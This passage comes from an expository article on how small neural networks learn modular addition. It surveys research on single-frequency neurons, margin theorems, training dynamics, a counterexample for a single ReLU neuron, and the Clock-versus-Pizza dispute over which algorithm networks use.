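Yip and colleagues read this sum as an estimate of the area under the curve h, as φ goes once around the circle. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines where the rectangle stands and how high it is, and the size of its weights determines the width. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

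∫ h(φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the wave that the network needs. If the first factor is negative, the sign inside the ReLU flips, but the integral is the same. With the first factor restored, each frequency contributes a multiple of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)). The squared network has cos²(w(a − b)/2) in place of the absolute value. In a network with all frequencies, using ReLU instead of squaring would lower the extra peaks at 2a and 2b from a half to a third of the main peak's height.

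A trained network has a limited number of neurons, so its estimate is not exact. By checking all inputs, Yip and colleagues found an average error of between 3% and 5% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency. They also derived guarantees that require only a single pass over the weights, without running the network on any of its 3,481 input pairs. For these they used the |x| half of ReLU, since the other half integrates to zero. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so within each rectangle the curve can stray from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled, gives:

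| Frequency | Actual relative error | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A bound below 1 means the explanation predicts something about the output on every input. But the bounds are 10 to 16 times the actual errors, so the explanation does not yet account for how accurate the network is. Yip and colleagues suggest that the errors partly cancel where rectangles overlap in one region and leave gaps in the next, but could not calculate this effect efficiently.

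The spacing of the phases supports the same conclusion. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Points scattered at random around a circle would have a standard deviation about equal to the average gap. "Evenly spread" therefore means that no part of the circle is favoured, not that the phases are regularly spaced.

The pattern is common in other training runs but not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, except those dominated by a constant. Across these 100 networks, the integration error was below 10% for 295 of the 358 network-frequency pairs.

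The small part of a neuron that its main frequency leaves unexplained also affects the network's output. If the integral fully described the computation, the logits would contain the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. A formula with this factor explains 86% of the variance in the logits, but the same formula without it explains 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weaker second wave, which in most neurons has twice the main frequency. When the difference between the inputs brings the factor close to zero, the main wave contributes almost nothing, and the second wave raises the correct answer's logit. The second wave lowers a neuron's tuning score, but it makes the network more reliable on the input pairs that its main frequencies handle worst.

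### What one neuron reveals

In the network of He and colleagues, four numbers per neuron are enough to predict, to a good approximation, its activation on all 529 pairs and its effect on all 23 logits. Raising the activation by v adds vB cos(wc − 2φ) to the logit for c, and no later component could compensate. We can therefore say definitely how changing a neuron affects the output, although this comes from reading the weights and not from an experiment on individual neurons.

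The four numbers are not enough to tell whether the network can add. He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons directly from the cosine formula and varied only which phases or frequencies were present. With all 11 frequencies and phases from the whole circle, the loss was 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. With phases from only a fifth of the circle, it was 4.82, worse than guessing, even though every neuron was still a perfect cosine. Using fewer frequencies also raised the loss, to an average of 0.029 with four frequencies and 1.64 with one.

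A wider range of phases sometimes gave a higher loss. Phases from three fifths of the circle gave a loss of about 10⁻⁹, but phases from four fifths gave 4 × 10⁻⁷. This is probably because the larger noise term contains 2φ, so the loss depends on how evenly the doubled phases cover the circle, and those from the three-fifths range cover it slightly more evenly.

The trained network also barely depends on any single neuron. In the units of the 17 + 9 example, the squared formula limits one neuron's contribution to any logit to 8/N, or about 0.17 with about 47 neurons per frequency. Removing a neuron can therefore narrow the gap between two answers' logits by at most 0.34. The right answer leads by at least 5.75, so changing the network's answer would require removing at least 17 neurons, even the most damaging ones. Removing neurons one at a time would show that none of the 512 is necessary,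 even though together they compute the network's answers.

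## One neuron trained alone, and why training usually selects one frequency

The cosine formula describes a trained neuron but doesn't explain why training produces it. A network can add correctly without single-frequency neurons. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives weights for a squaring network that get every pair right even though they are spread over many frequencies. Training must therefore favour single-frequency neurons, and for squaring neurons the main reason is that a fixed amount of weight produces more useful output when all of it is at one frequency.

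### What a neuron loses by mixing frequencies

Suppose a neuron squares its total input, and its input weights contain two different frequencies, k and l:

u(n) = cos(2πkn/p) + cos(2πln/p)

The activation is u(a)² + u(b)² + 2u(a)u(b). The two squares contain cross terms at the frequencies k + l and k − l, but each square depends on one input only and so carries no information about the sum. The product 2u(a)u(b) expands into four products of waves. Two of these combine waves of the same frequency and, as in the earlier networks, produce the useful wave in a + b. The other two combine different frequencies, for example

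2 cos(2πka/p) cos(2πlb/p) = cos(2π(ka + lb)/p) + cos(2π(ka − lb)/p)

To see what these do, call the sum s and replace b by s − a:

ka + lb = (k − l)a + ls
ka − lb = (k + l)a − ls

Every sum s has p pairs, one for each value of a. Across those pairs, the useful wave cos(2πks/p) stays the same, but the mixed terms go through k − l and k + l full cycles and average to zero. They could stay constant only if k − l or k + l were a multiple of p, which is impossible for two different frequencies below p/2. The mixed terms therefore add noise on individual pairs but favour no answer on average.

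Morwani and colleagues derived a formula for what remains. At frequency k, let Uₖ and Vₖ be the amplitudes of the neuron's weights for a and b, and Wₖ the amplitude of its output weights. Let δₖ be the difference between the output phase and the sum of the two input phases. In these terms, the neuron widens the gap between the right answer's logit and the average wrong one by an average of

p/(2(p − 1)) · Σ UₖVₖWₖ cos δₖ

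Each frequency contributes a product of three amplitudes to the neuron's useful output, so splitting the weights between frequencies reduces the total. If a neuron divides the same total energy equally between two frequencies, every amplitude falls by a factor of √2 and every product by a factor of 2.83. The two products together give 71% of what a single frequency would give, and an equal split among 11 frequencies gives 30%. If the useful output grew only with the square of the amplitude, splitting would not reduce it, so the cross terms alone do not explain the preference for one frequency.

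### The margin theorem

Morwani and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about whole networks. A network's margin on a pair is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit, and its overall margin is the smallest of these over all p² pairs. Larger weights give larger margins, so a fair comparison has to fix the total size of the weights. The theorem measures this size by cubing the length of each neuron's full weight vector, adding up the cubes and taking the cube root.

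The theorem covers squaring networks without added constants, with p an odd prime and at least 4(p − 1) neurons. In any such network with the largest possible margin, every neuron has a single frequency, with equal amplitudes in its three lists of weights and δ = 0. This is the form of Gromov's handwritten weights. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 also occurs in at least one neuron. The largest margin is

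√(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

which is exactly the average gap that one ideal neuron of length 1 would produce. More neurons cannot raise this average for the same total size, but they can even out the differences between pairs until every pair reaches it.

The special norm matches the way squaring neurons scale. Doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its cubed length by eight, so the norm favours neither a few large neurons nor many small ones. Ordinary weight decay would favour a few large neurons because it penalises squared length, which only quadruples.

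An existing result links the margin to training with cross-entropy loss, which all these experiments use. As the penalty on the norm shrinks towards zero, the weights that minimise the penalised loss approach the largest margin. The result does not prove that gradient descent finds those weights. In the experiments of Morwani and colleagues, squaring networks trained with the special penalty approached the predicted margin, and their neurons had top shares of almost exactly 1. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty, where the top shares clustered around 0.9.

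The theorem predicts the shape of the neurons better than it predicts the number of frequencies. The transformers that add modulo 113 and modulo 59 solve the task with only a few of the frequencies needed for the largest margin, although the trained p = 23 network has them all.

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to sums of r numbers, using neurons that raise their total input to the power r. Expanding this power gives a product of r waves, one for each number, and again only matching frequencies produce a wave in the sum. The required width is 4^(r−1) (p − 1), which matches the earlier condition when r = 2. This width grows exponentially with r, as did the width Doshi and colleagues needed for their handwritten weights, though Li and colleagues note that a smaller width might be enough. For four numbers modulo 47, the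 formula gives 2,944 neurons. In a trained network of that size, the neurons had top shares of almost 1 and were spread nearly evenly over all 23 frequencies.

### How frequencies compete within a neuron

A neuron starts with random weights, which contain every frequency. He et al. analysed how gradient descent changes these weights in squaring neurons that start with very small weights and train on all pairs. At first, all the logits are close to zero, so the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p. Lowering the loss is then approximately the same as widening the average gap in the formula above, which favours single frequencies. At this stage the neurons barely affect one another, and the frequencies within each neuron also evolve independently.

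For one frequency in one neuron, let A be the amplitude of the input weights, which a and b share, and B the amplitude of the output weights. Let D be the misalignment, the difference between the output phase and twice the input phase. Apart from a common factor, the rates of change are

dA/dt = 2AB cos D
dB/dt = A² cos D
dD/dt = −(4B − A²/B) sin D

A frequency's amplitude grows fastest when its misalignment D is 0. If D is more than a quarter turn, cos D is negative and the amplitude shrinks until the phases have turned enough to bring D below a quarter turn. Larger amplitudes speed up both the growth and the turning.

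Once two frequencies are aligned, even a modest lead widens quickly, because each amplitude grows roughly in proportion to its square. Suppose their input amplitudes start at 1 and 0.8, with A² = 2B² for both. When the first reaches 10, the second is at 2.9, and when the first reaches 100, the second is only at 3.8. The equations stop being accurate once the weights are large enough to change the predicted probabilities, but if the starting weights are small enough, one frequency is far ahead by then.

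He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates. They prove that when frequencies start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate with high probability. The evidence for the role of starting amplitude comes from the growth equations and from experiments. When they varied both starting values and measured the amplitude after 10,000 steps, a larger starting amplitude and a smaller misalignment each led to a larger final amplitude. The mechanism also explains why neurons in the same network end up with different frequencies.

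A neuron's other frequencies remain after one wins the competition, and when some pairs are missing from the training data, weight decay plays a large part in removing them. He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. By about step 2,200, it had memorised its training pairs, and its neurons had begun to show a leading frequency with noise at the others. The loss gradient then kept the leading frequency growing while weight decay pruned the rest, and the test loss fell sharply. After about step 10,000, the loss gradient was so small that weight decay dominated, and the remaining pruning was slow.

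### Learning frequencies in steps

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) follows the process beyond the first frequency, again for squaring neurons with small starting weights but with a squared-error loss. In this account, a small neuron is dormant, meaning that it contributes almost nothing to the output and its weights change direction much faster than they grow. The direction moves towards whatever correlates best with the network's remaining error. Eventually one neuron becomes large enough to affect the output, and the active neurons together reduce the loss until it levels off. The dormant neurons then turn towards the error that is left and the process repeats, so the loss falls in steps.

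For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues proved that the best direction for a dormant neuron has a single frequency, the strongest one in the input encoding. There are no other local maxima, so the neuron cannot settle on a mixture of frequencies. Six neurons with the same frequency are enough to fit it fully, after which the next strongest frequency takes its place.

They tested this with p = 20, representing each number by a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A network of 18 neurons learned the waves in that order. The theory also gives a minimum waiting time that is inversely proportional to the cube of a frequency's strength, so halving the strength multiplies this minimum by eight if the dormant neurons are equally large in both cases.

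In most modular-addition networks, however, each number has its own input. This encoding contains all frequencies at equal strength, so the theory predicts no order among them and the starting weights must determine it, as in the competition He and colleagues describe. The stepwise account also simplifies training by assuming that all neurons of one frequency become active together. Kunin and colleagues have not proved in general that the account matches gradient descent, although their simulations followed it closely.

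### A ReLU neuron that selects no frequency

Squaring neurons respond to almost every pair, but a ReLU neuron can be inactive on most of them. This difference matters for whether a single ReLU neuron trained alone always settles on one frequency. The language model Claude Fable 5, directed by the mathematician Lionel Levine, formulated this open problem in 2026. Memana (August 2026) proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that the neuron does not always settle on one frequency.

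The neuron has separate weights u(a) and v(b) for its inputs and w(c) for its output. It trains on all p² pairs with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. The conjecture was that if the neuron is active on at least one pair at the start, with probability 1 its weights approach a fixed direction that has all its energy at one frequency, leaving out constants. A single neuron cannot learn addition, so the conjecture concerns only its tuning. The smallest interesting prime is 5, because p = 3 has only one frequency.

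Memana's counterexample starts from these weights, with ε, A and B all positive:

u(0) = v(0) = ε/2, and every other input weight is −B
w(0) = −A, and every other output weight is 0

If B is larger than ε/2, the total input is positive only for the pair (0, 0), where it equals ε. The right answer to 0 + 0 is 0, but the neuron's output weight for 0 is negative, so its activation lowers the right answer's logit. Gradient descent reduces this effect by lowering the activation and raising w(0) at the same time.

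To find out which change finishes first, let s = u(0) + v(0) be the activation, and let g be the amount by which the other output weights exceed w(0). If q is the probability of the right answer, then

ds/dt = −(2/p²)(1 − q)g
dg/dt = −(1 − q)s/(p(p − 1))

Dividing one equation by the other shows that the following quantity never changes while the neuron is active:

g² − ps²/(2(p − 1))

Its starting value is A² − pε²/(2(p − 1)). If A is large enough to make this positive, g cannot reach zero, so the activation reaches zero while the output weight for the right answer is still too low. For example, with p = 5 and A = ε = 1, g has fallen only from 1 to 0.61 when s reaches zero. The other pairs stay inactive throughout, because u(0) and v(0) only decrease. The neuron is then inactive on every pair, a state called a dead ReLU, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change again.

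The final weights have no preferred frequency. Apart from a constant, each of the three lists is a single spike at 0. For a spike of height h, the Fourier sums give Cₖ = 2h/p and Sₖ = 0 at every frequency, so all (p − 1)/2 frequencies have equal energy. Each has a 2/(p − 1) share of the energy, which is the lowest top share any list of weights can have. This share is one half for p = 5 and one eleventh for p = 23.

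The cross-term argument fails for a neuron that is active on only one pair, because the argument relies on an average over all the pairs with the same sum.

Memana's exact starting point has probability zero, but nearby starting points lead to the same kind of failure. After any small enough change to the weights, the neuron is still active only on (0, 0), still dies, and still has energy at more than one frequency. These starting points fill a small region, and normally distributed random weights fall in any such region with positive probability. The proof gives no estimate of that probability. For large p this failure is presumably rare, since a random start makes the neuron active on about half of all pairs on average.

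### The variant that memorises one entry

The conjecture can also fail when the neuron survives. In an appendix that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana edited, the neuron again starts out active only on (0, 0), but its output weight for 0 is higher than its other output weights. A larger activation now lowers the loss, so both the activation and the output weight for 0 keep growing.

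As u(0) rises, the total input for pairs such as (0, 3) also rises towards zero. If the neuron became active on that pair, it would raise the logit for 0, which is the wrong answer. The gradient therefore pushes v(3) down just fast enough to hold the total input at zero. The same happens for every pair that contains one 0, and the neuron stays inactive on the remaining pairs.

In the end, the neuron memorises one entry of the addition table. It predicts the answer to 0 + 0 with near certainty and has no effect on any other pair, so the loss approaches (p² − 1)/p² · log p. For p = 5 this is 1.545, compared with 1.609 for guessing. The weights grow without limit, but their direction converges, and each frequency again has a share of 2/(p − 1).

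Together, the two constructions refute the claim that a single ReLU neuron aligns with one frequency with probability 1. The appendix shows that the failure also occurs under gradient descent with fixed steps, and with smooth activation functions that are exactly zero for negative inputs. Whether it occurs with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive, is an open question. The proofs do not cover Adam, momentum or training on small batches.

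The constructions do not contradict the earlier results on wide networks. The margin theorem requires at least 16 neurons even for p = 5, and the competition He and colleagues analysed involves squaring neurons with small starting weights. A dead neuron in a wide network adds nothing to the logits, so the remaining neurons can still compute the sum. Weight decay would not give the dead neuron a frequency, because it shrinks all the weights by the same factor and leaves each frequency's share of the energy unchanged.

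### Wrong labels and other learning rules

Single-frequency tuning also depends on the training data. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer ReLU networks on half of the pairs modulo 113 after replacing up to 80% of the training labels with random wrong answers. Large networks memorised the wrong answers, and they performed poorly on unseen pairs when a large share of the labels was wrong.

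Liu and Lu then found the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and deleted every other frequency from all three of its weight lists. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the filtered network was almost perfectly accurate on unseen pairs, so the strongest frequencies were performing the addition. A network built from the deleted frequencies mostly reproduced the wrong labels, which the weaker frequencies had therefore stored. When more labels were wrong, fewer neurons were strongly periodic.

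Removing whole neurons was much less effective than filtering within them. Liu and Lu ranked neurons by the inverse participation ratio of their output weights and kept the most periodic ones, but this recovered only a small part of the improvement. In these networks, one neuron often holds both part of the rule and part of the noise. Separating the two requires knowing in advance that the rule is periodic.

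The learning rule, meaning how training calculates and applies weight changes, affects how many neurons take part in the computation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared many such rules on addition modulo 31, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. Every rule that led to generalisation produced the same Fourier-based computation. Some rules produced only memorisation, including one that used just the sign of each gradient and one that passed errors backwards through fixed random weights. Networks trained with these rules still had near-zero accuracy on unseen pairs after 15,000 passes through the data.

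When Sager and colleagues trained with Adam and weight decay, the outgoing weights of the first hidden layer were as concentrated as if about 154 of its 256 neurons contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing. This effective number rose to 254 when they gave every neuron a gradient of the same size, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. They traced the difference to weight decay, which shrank the outgoing weights of neurons whose gradients were too small to counteract it. Weight decay can therefore prune whole neurons as well as frequencies within a neuron. The evidence for a shared algorithm comes from the input frequencies and the logits, so it does not show that the neurons are equally well tuned under every training rule.

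## The dispute over which algorithm the frequency neurons carry out

Knowing every neuron's frequency isn't enough to determine which algorithm a network uses to add. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary learned attention and appeared to use the Clock, the angle-adding method of the transformer that adds modulo 113. The other had constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight, and its logits did not fit the Clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues called its method the Pizza. Other researchers have since argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single method.

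### Adding by averaging

Both methods place each number a on a circle at the angle wa. The Clock then multiplies waves to add the two angles. The Pizza only averages the two points, which gives the midpoint

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The sum of the inputs determines which line through the centre the midpoint lies on, and their difference determines how far it is from the centre. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 3 are at 30° and 90°, so their midpoint is at 60°. On the dial, 6 and 10 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is on the opposite side, at 240°. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 60° and 240°. The network therefore has to identify the line closest to the midpoint, and the regions around these lines look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

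Since the same sum can appear on either side of the centre, the next step must ignore half turns. Doubling the angle does this, because twice 60° and twice 240° both come to 120°, the position of 4 on the dial. An absolute value is enough to double an angle approximately:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Two ReLU neurons with opposite inputs can supply each absolute value. The output weights then compare the result with each candidate answer c, and the logit is

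|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock's logit is the second factor alone.

Two absolute values approximate the doubling only roughly (at t = 22.5° they give 0.54, when the exact value is 0.71), but trained networks use many more. In a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found 44 hidden units contributing to one circle, and their combined output closely followed a cosine of the doubled angle. Most hidden units contributed to only one circle, so the Pizza algorithm also uses single-frequency neurons. Yip and colleagues point out that this work established the doubling by running the MLP on every input, which does not explain how the neurons produce it. They explain it by describing the layer as performing numerical integration.

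The method fails when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On the dial, 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have different answers, but all three pairs have their midpoint at the centre. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is odd, but for p = 59 the first factor can still be as low as 0.027, which leaves almost no signal.

Other frequencies help, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. The constant-attention network also has, for each of its three main circles, an "accompanying" circle with twice the frequency. The midpoint on that circle already has the angle w(a + b), so it needs no doubling, and the output weights turn it into

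−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

For opposite inputs, w(a − b) is half a turn and the first cosine is −1, so this term supports the right answer at full strength. The weaker second wave that Yip and colleagues found in most of their neurons has the same effect. The accompanying circles matter little in the finished network, which is still 99.7% accurate without them.

### Tests at p = 59

To examine one circle at a time, Zhong and colleagues kept only two of the embedding table's principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula then explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance in the logits, depending on the circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

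The Clock and Pizza formulas are so similar that if a network's logits followed the Pizza formula perfectly, the Clock formula would still explain 8/π², or 81%, of their variance. This figure is the square of the average of |cos| divided by the average of cos². Sager and colleagues found the same 0.81 with artificial logits, and also when they fitted the Pizza formula to Clock logits. The 75% therefore does not mean that the Clock is partly right. A good fit to one formula is weak evidence for it unless the other fits clearly worse, as it does here.

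With a single circle, the constant-attention network was correct on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences a − b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4%. The learned-attention network needed only three circles to reach 100% accuracy, and with a single circle its accuracy did not depend on the difference.

Zhong and colleagues also introduced two measures that do not require isolating circles:

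- Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients, and it equals 1 if the network uses only the sum of the embeddings. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the gradients differ.
- Distance irrelevance uses the logits of the right answers. It is their standard deviation among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by their standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference almost fully determines the logit, and a value near 1 means that it has little influence.

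| Measure | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

They then trained many transformers whose attention was a mixture of constant and learned. Among networks with circular embeddings, the Pizza dominated when the learned share was low and the Clock when it was high. In wider networks, the switch required a higher learned share. They attribute this pattern to attention being able to multiply, whereas the linear and ReLU layers, which become more capable with width, favour absolute values. At a width of 1,024, after several attempts, they obtained a Pizza even with fully learned attention, so a network that can multiply through attention does not always do so.

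### The same tuning with different phases

The formulas for two-layer networks show how neurons with identical tuning can produce either kind of logit. Suppose a neuron's total input is cos(wa − φ₁) + cos(wb − φ₂) and its output weights have the phase φ₁ + φ₂, as in Gromov's handwritten network. Take all the neurons in a frequency group that share the same difference φ₁ − φ₂, and suppose their output phases are evenly spread. Their combined contribution is proportional to

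|cos((w(a − b) − (φ₁ − φ₂))/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

If φ₁ = φ₂ in every neuron, this is the Pizza formula. If φ₁ − φ₂ is spread evenly around the circle across neurons, the first factor averages to 2/π, and the group produces the Clock's logits. Neither case requires an attention head to multiply. Every neuron's input weights have a top share of 1 in both groups, which differ only in how the two input phases are related.

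Logits alone don't reliably show which steps a network used to compute them. Sager and colleagues measured distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in all their networks and concluded that none used the Pizza algorithm. Those networks have no attention, and each neuron has separate weights for a and b, so its two phases can differ. The result rules out the logits that the Pizza algorithm would produce, but it doesn't show that the networks multiply in the way attention can. The constant-attention network of Yip and colleagues averages its inputs, yet the Clock formula fits its logits better.

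### The approximate Chinese remainder scheme

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract procedure. They start from a "simple neuron", the one in the previous formula. It has one wave in a and one in b, with the same frequency but possibly different phases, and an output wave whose phase is the sum of those two phases.

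To compare neurons of different frequencies, they reorder the inputs so that every wave has frequency 1. For example, one of the Pizza's circles at p = 59 has frequency 17. Because 17 × 7 = 2 × 59 + 1, increasing the input by 7 moves the wave through two full turns plus 1/59 of a turn. Listing the inputs in the order 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on therefore makes the wave rise and fall only once. After this reordering, neurons from the two transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained looked alike.

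It is easiest to see which inputs produce the same value in a neuron when its frequency divides the modulus. With p = 66 and frequency 11, the wave cos(2π · 11a/66) equals cos(2πa/6), so it depends only on the remainder of a after division by 6. The 66 numbers fall into six sets of 11, called cosets, such as {0, 6, 12, …, 60}. With a phase of zero, the wave equals 1 on that coset and ½ on the cosets with remainders 1 and 5. It is negative on the other three, where ReLU would return zero.

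Because p = 67 is prime, a wave of frequency 11 has no exact cosets. A step of 6 takes the wave through almost one full cycle, so its value is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and −6, and 0.982 at 12 and −12. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of inputs an approximate coset. Its members produce similar but not identical activations.

By the Chinese remainder theorem, remainders for several divisors with no common factor determine a number uniquely, up to a multiple of their product. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the approximate version, each frequency group gives high scores to the answers in one approximate coset, and only the right answer scores highly in every group. The transformer that adds modulo 113 fits this description, because wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one at one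 frequency score lower at others.

The scheme is very general. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but they note that any sinusoid satisfies the theorem. In the example with p = 67, the wave is positive on 33 of the 67 numbers, and all 33 count as one approximate coset. The theorem therefore adds little to the statement that a neuron has a single frequency. Evidence for the scheme has to come from whether trained neurons are simple and how many frequencies the networks use.

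The evidence that networks preferentially learn exact cosets is mixed. McCracken and colleagues found that they did at p = 66, but at p = 91, which is 7 × 13, frequencies across 100,000 training runs were uniformly distributed, just as at the prime 89. The researchers had expected networks to learn the exact theorem, and results like this led them to the approximate version.

The simple-neuron account explains why some networks' embeddings do not look circular. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had clearly circular embeddings, and others showed lines or tangled curves. McCracken and colleagues attribute these shapes to plotting two principal components of different frequencies against each other. In one network, two components of frequency 35 formed a circle, while a component of frequency 35 plotted against one of frequency 8 formed a tangled curve.

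### Why a few frequencies are enough

A single frequency leaves only a small margin between the correct answer and some wrong ones, as in the transformer that adds modulo 113. If a network uses more frequencies, chosen at random, each has some chance of giving a particular wrong answer a high score, but the chance that many of them do falls exponentially with the number of frequencies. The number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to the modulus p, so a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough to exclude them all.

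McCracken and colleagues give a condition for m random frequencies of equal strength. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.16, this becomes m > ln p, where ln p is about 4.7 for p = 113 and 4.1 for p = 59. The transformers described earlier used five and four frequencies, respectively.

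The close match means little, because one can choose δ and ρ freely and the paper says it is unclear which values suit real networks. The proof is also partly heuristic, since it replaces each cosine with a parabola even where the two differ widely. The logarithmic growth itself is sound. For prime p, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, also gives logarithmic growth, with about 2.8 ln p frequencies at the same settings. McCracken and colleagues also counted frequencies in networks with moduli up to 4,999, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well.

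Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs (a separate input for each number, with no embedding table) learn nearly all of the roughly p/2 frequencies. This agrees with the margin theorem, which requires every frequency. Frequencies also compete within each neuron almost independently of the other neurons, so with several hundred neurons, every frequency is likely to dominate at least one.

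Adding either a trainable embedding table or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why. The table has 128 dimensions and 29 frequencies need only 58, so a lack of space does not explain the reduction. One conjecture is that neurons reading from a shared table stop competing independently, because a frequency that some of them have strengthened becomes easier for the rest to use. The networks of Sager and colleagues, which have one-hot inputs and two hidden layers, also rely on relatively few frequencies. In those trained with Adam, the strongest frequencies, an average of 6.7 out of 15, were enough to recover 95% of the test accuracy.

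### First-degree and second-degree fits

The two groups also describe individual neurons differently. Nanda and colleagues fitted them with degree-2 polynomials, whereas McCracken and colleagues fitted first-layer neurons with degree-1 formulas, which leave out the products of waves. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, contrasts the degree-1 description with the earlier finding.

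Much of the contrast arises because Nanda and colleagues fitted activations after ReLU, while the degree-1 formulas describe the total input before ReLU. ReLU can turn a degree-1 input into a degree-2 activation. Neuron 0 in the p = 113 transformer is consistent with this, and its waves in a and b have equal phases, as in the Pizza algorithm.

The remaining dispute is over how much multiplication attention performs before the neurons receive their inputs. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that multiply. McCracken and colleagues found that degree-1 formulas fitted the first layer of their transformers very well across many learning rates and weight-decay settings. In most settings, replacing the neurons of one-layer networks with these formulas left accuracy at 100%. The fits were looser in narrow networks, where neurons often had a visible second frequency. In deeper transformers, the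 later layers also needed degree-2 terms, whereas degree-1 formulas could suffice for every layer of networks without attention.

### A frequency group as one shape

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) studies all the neurons that share a frequency as a group. For p = 59, each of the 3,481 input pairs gives one point, whose coordinates are the total inputs to the group's neurons. These points lie on a manifold, a smooth shape such as a circle or curved surface, which may have far fewer dimensions than the group has neurons.

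For simple neurons, the phases determine the shape. If every neuron has φ₁ = φ₂, the points fill a flat disc with the coordinates

(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb)

which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. If the two phases vary independently, the points lie in four dimensions, at (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb), and form a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. Neither case gives the Clock's circle, on which the position depends only on a + b. That circle requires products, which simple neurons do not have before ReLU.

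The researchers compared the original Pizza and Clock transformers, which Zhong and colleagues had trained, with two simpler networks, one that adds the embeddings of a and b and one that places them side by side. In the examples they show, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the adding network and in both transformers, so even the Clock model had a disc in the frequency group examined. The side-by-side network needed four components, each explaining about 25%, as expected for a torus.

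To see whether this was typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each design and recorded the input pair that activated each neuron most. When a neuron's phases for a and b are equal, this pair lies at or near a = b. Most neurons in the adding network and in both transformers had pairs close to that diagonal, while the pairs in the side-by-side network were spread widely.

The maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was about 0.02 to 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer and 0.17 to 0.21 between either kind and the side-by-side network. The small difference between the transformers was still statistically significant, and learned attention produced slightly more neurons away from the diagonal.

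Another test counted the holes in the shape of each layer's representation. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed space. In 100 networks for each design and depth, the first layer's shape was usually a disc in the adding network and both transformers, and a torus in the side-by-side network. Later layers and the logits moved towards a circle, the shape of the answers. The method can miss a small hole, so it sometimes classified a ring as a disc.

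Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated the two measures from the original Pizza study. For gradient symmetricity, they used all 59³ combinations of a, b and c instead of the 100 sampled in the original. Neither measure always separated constant from learned attention, but the discrepancy between the two designs was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which they rate as a very strong difference, and 0.21 for distance irrelevance.

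### Facts and levels of description

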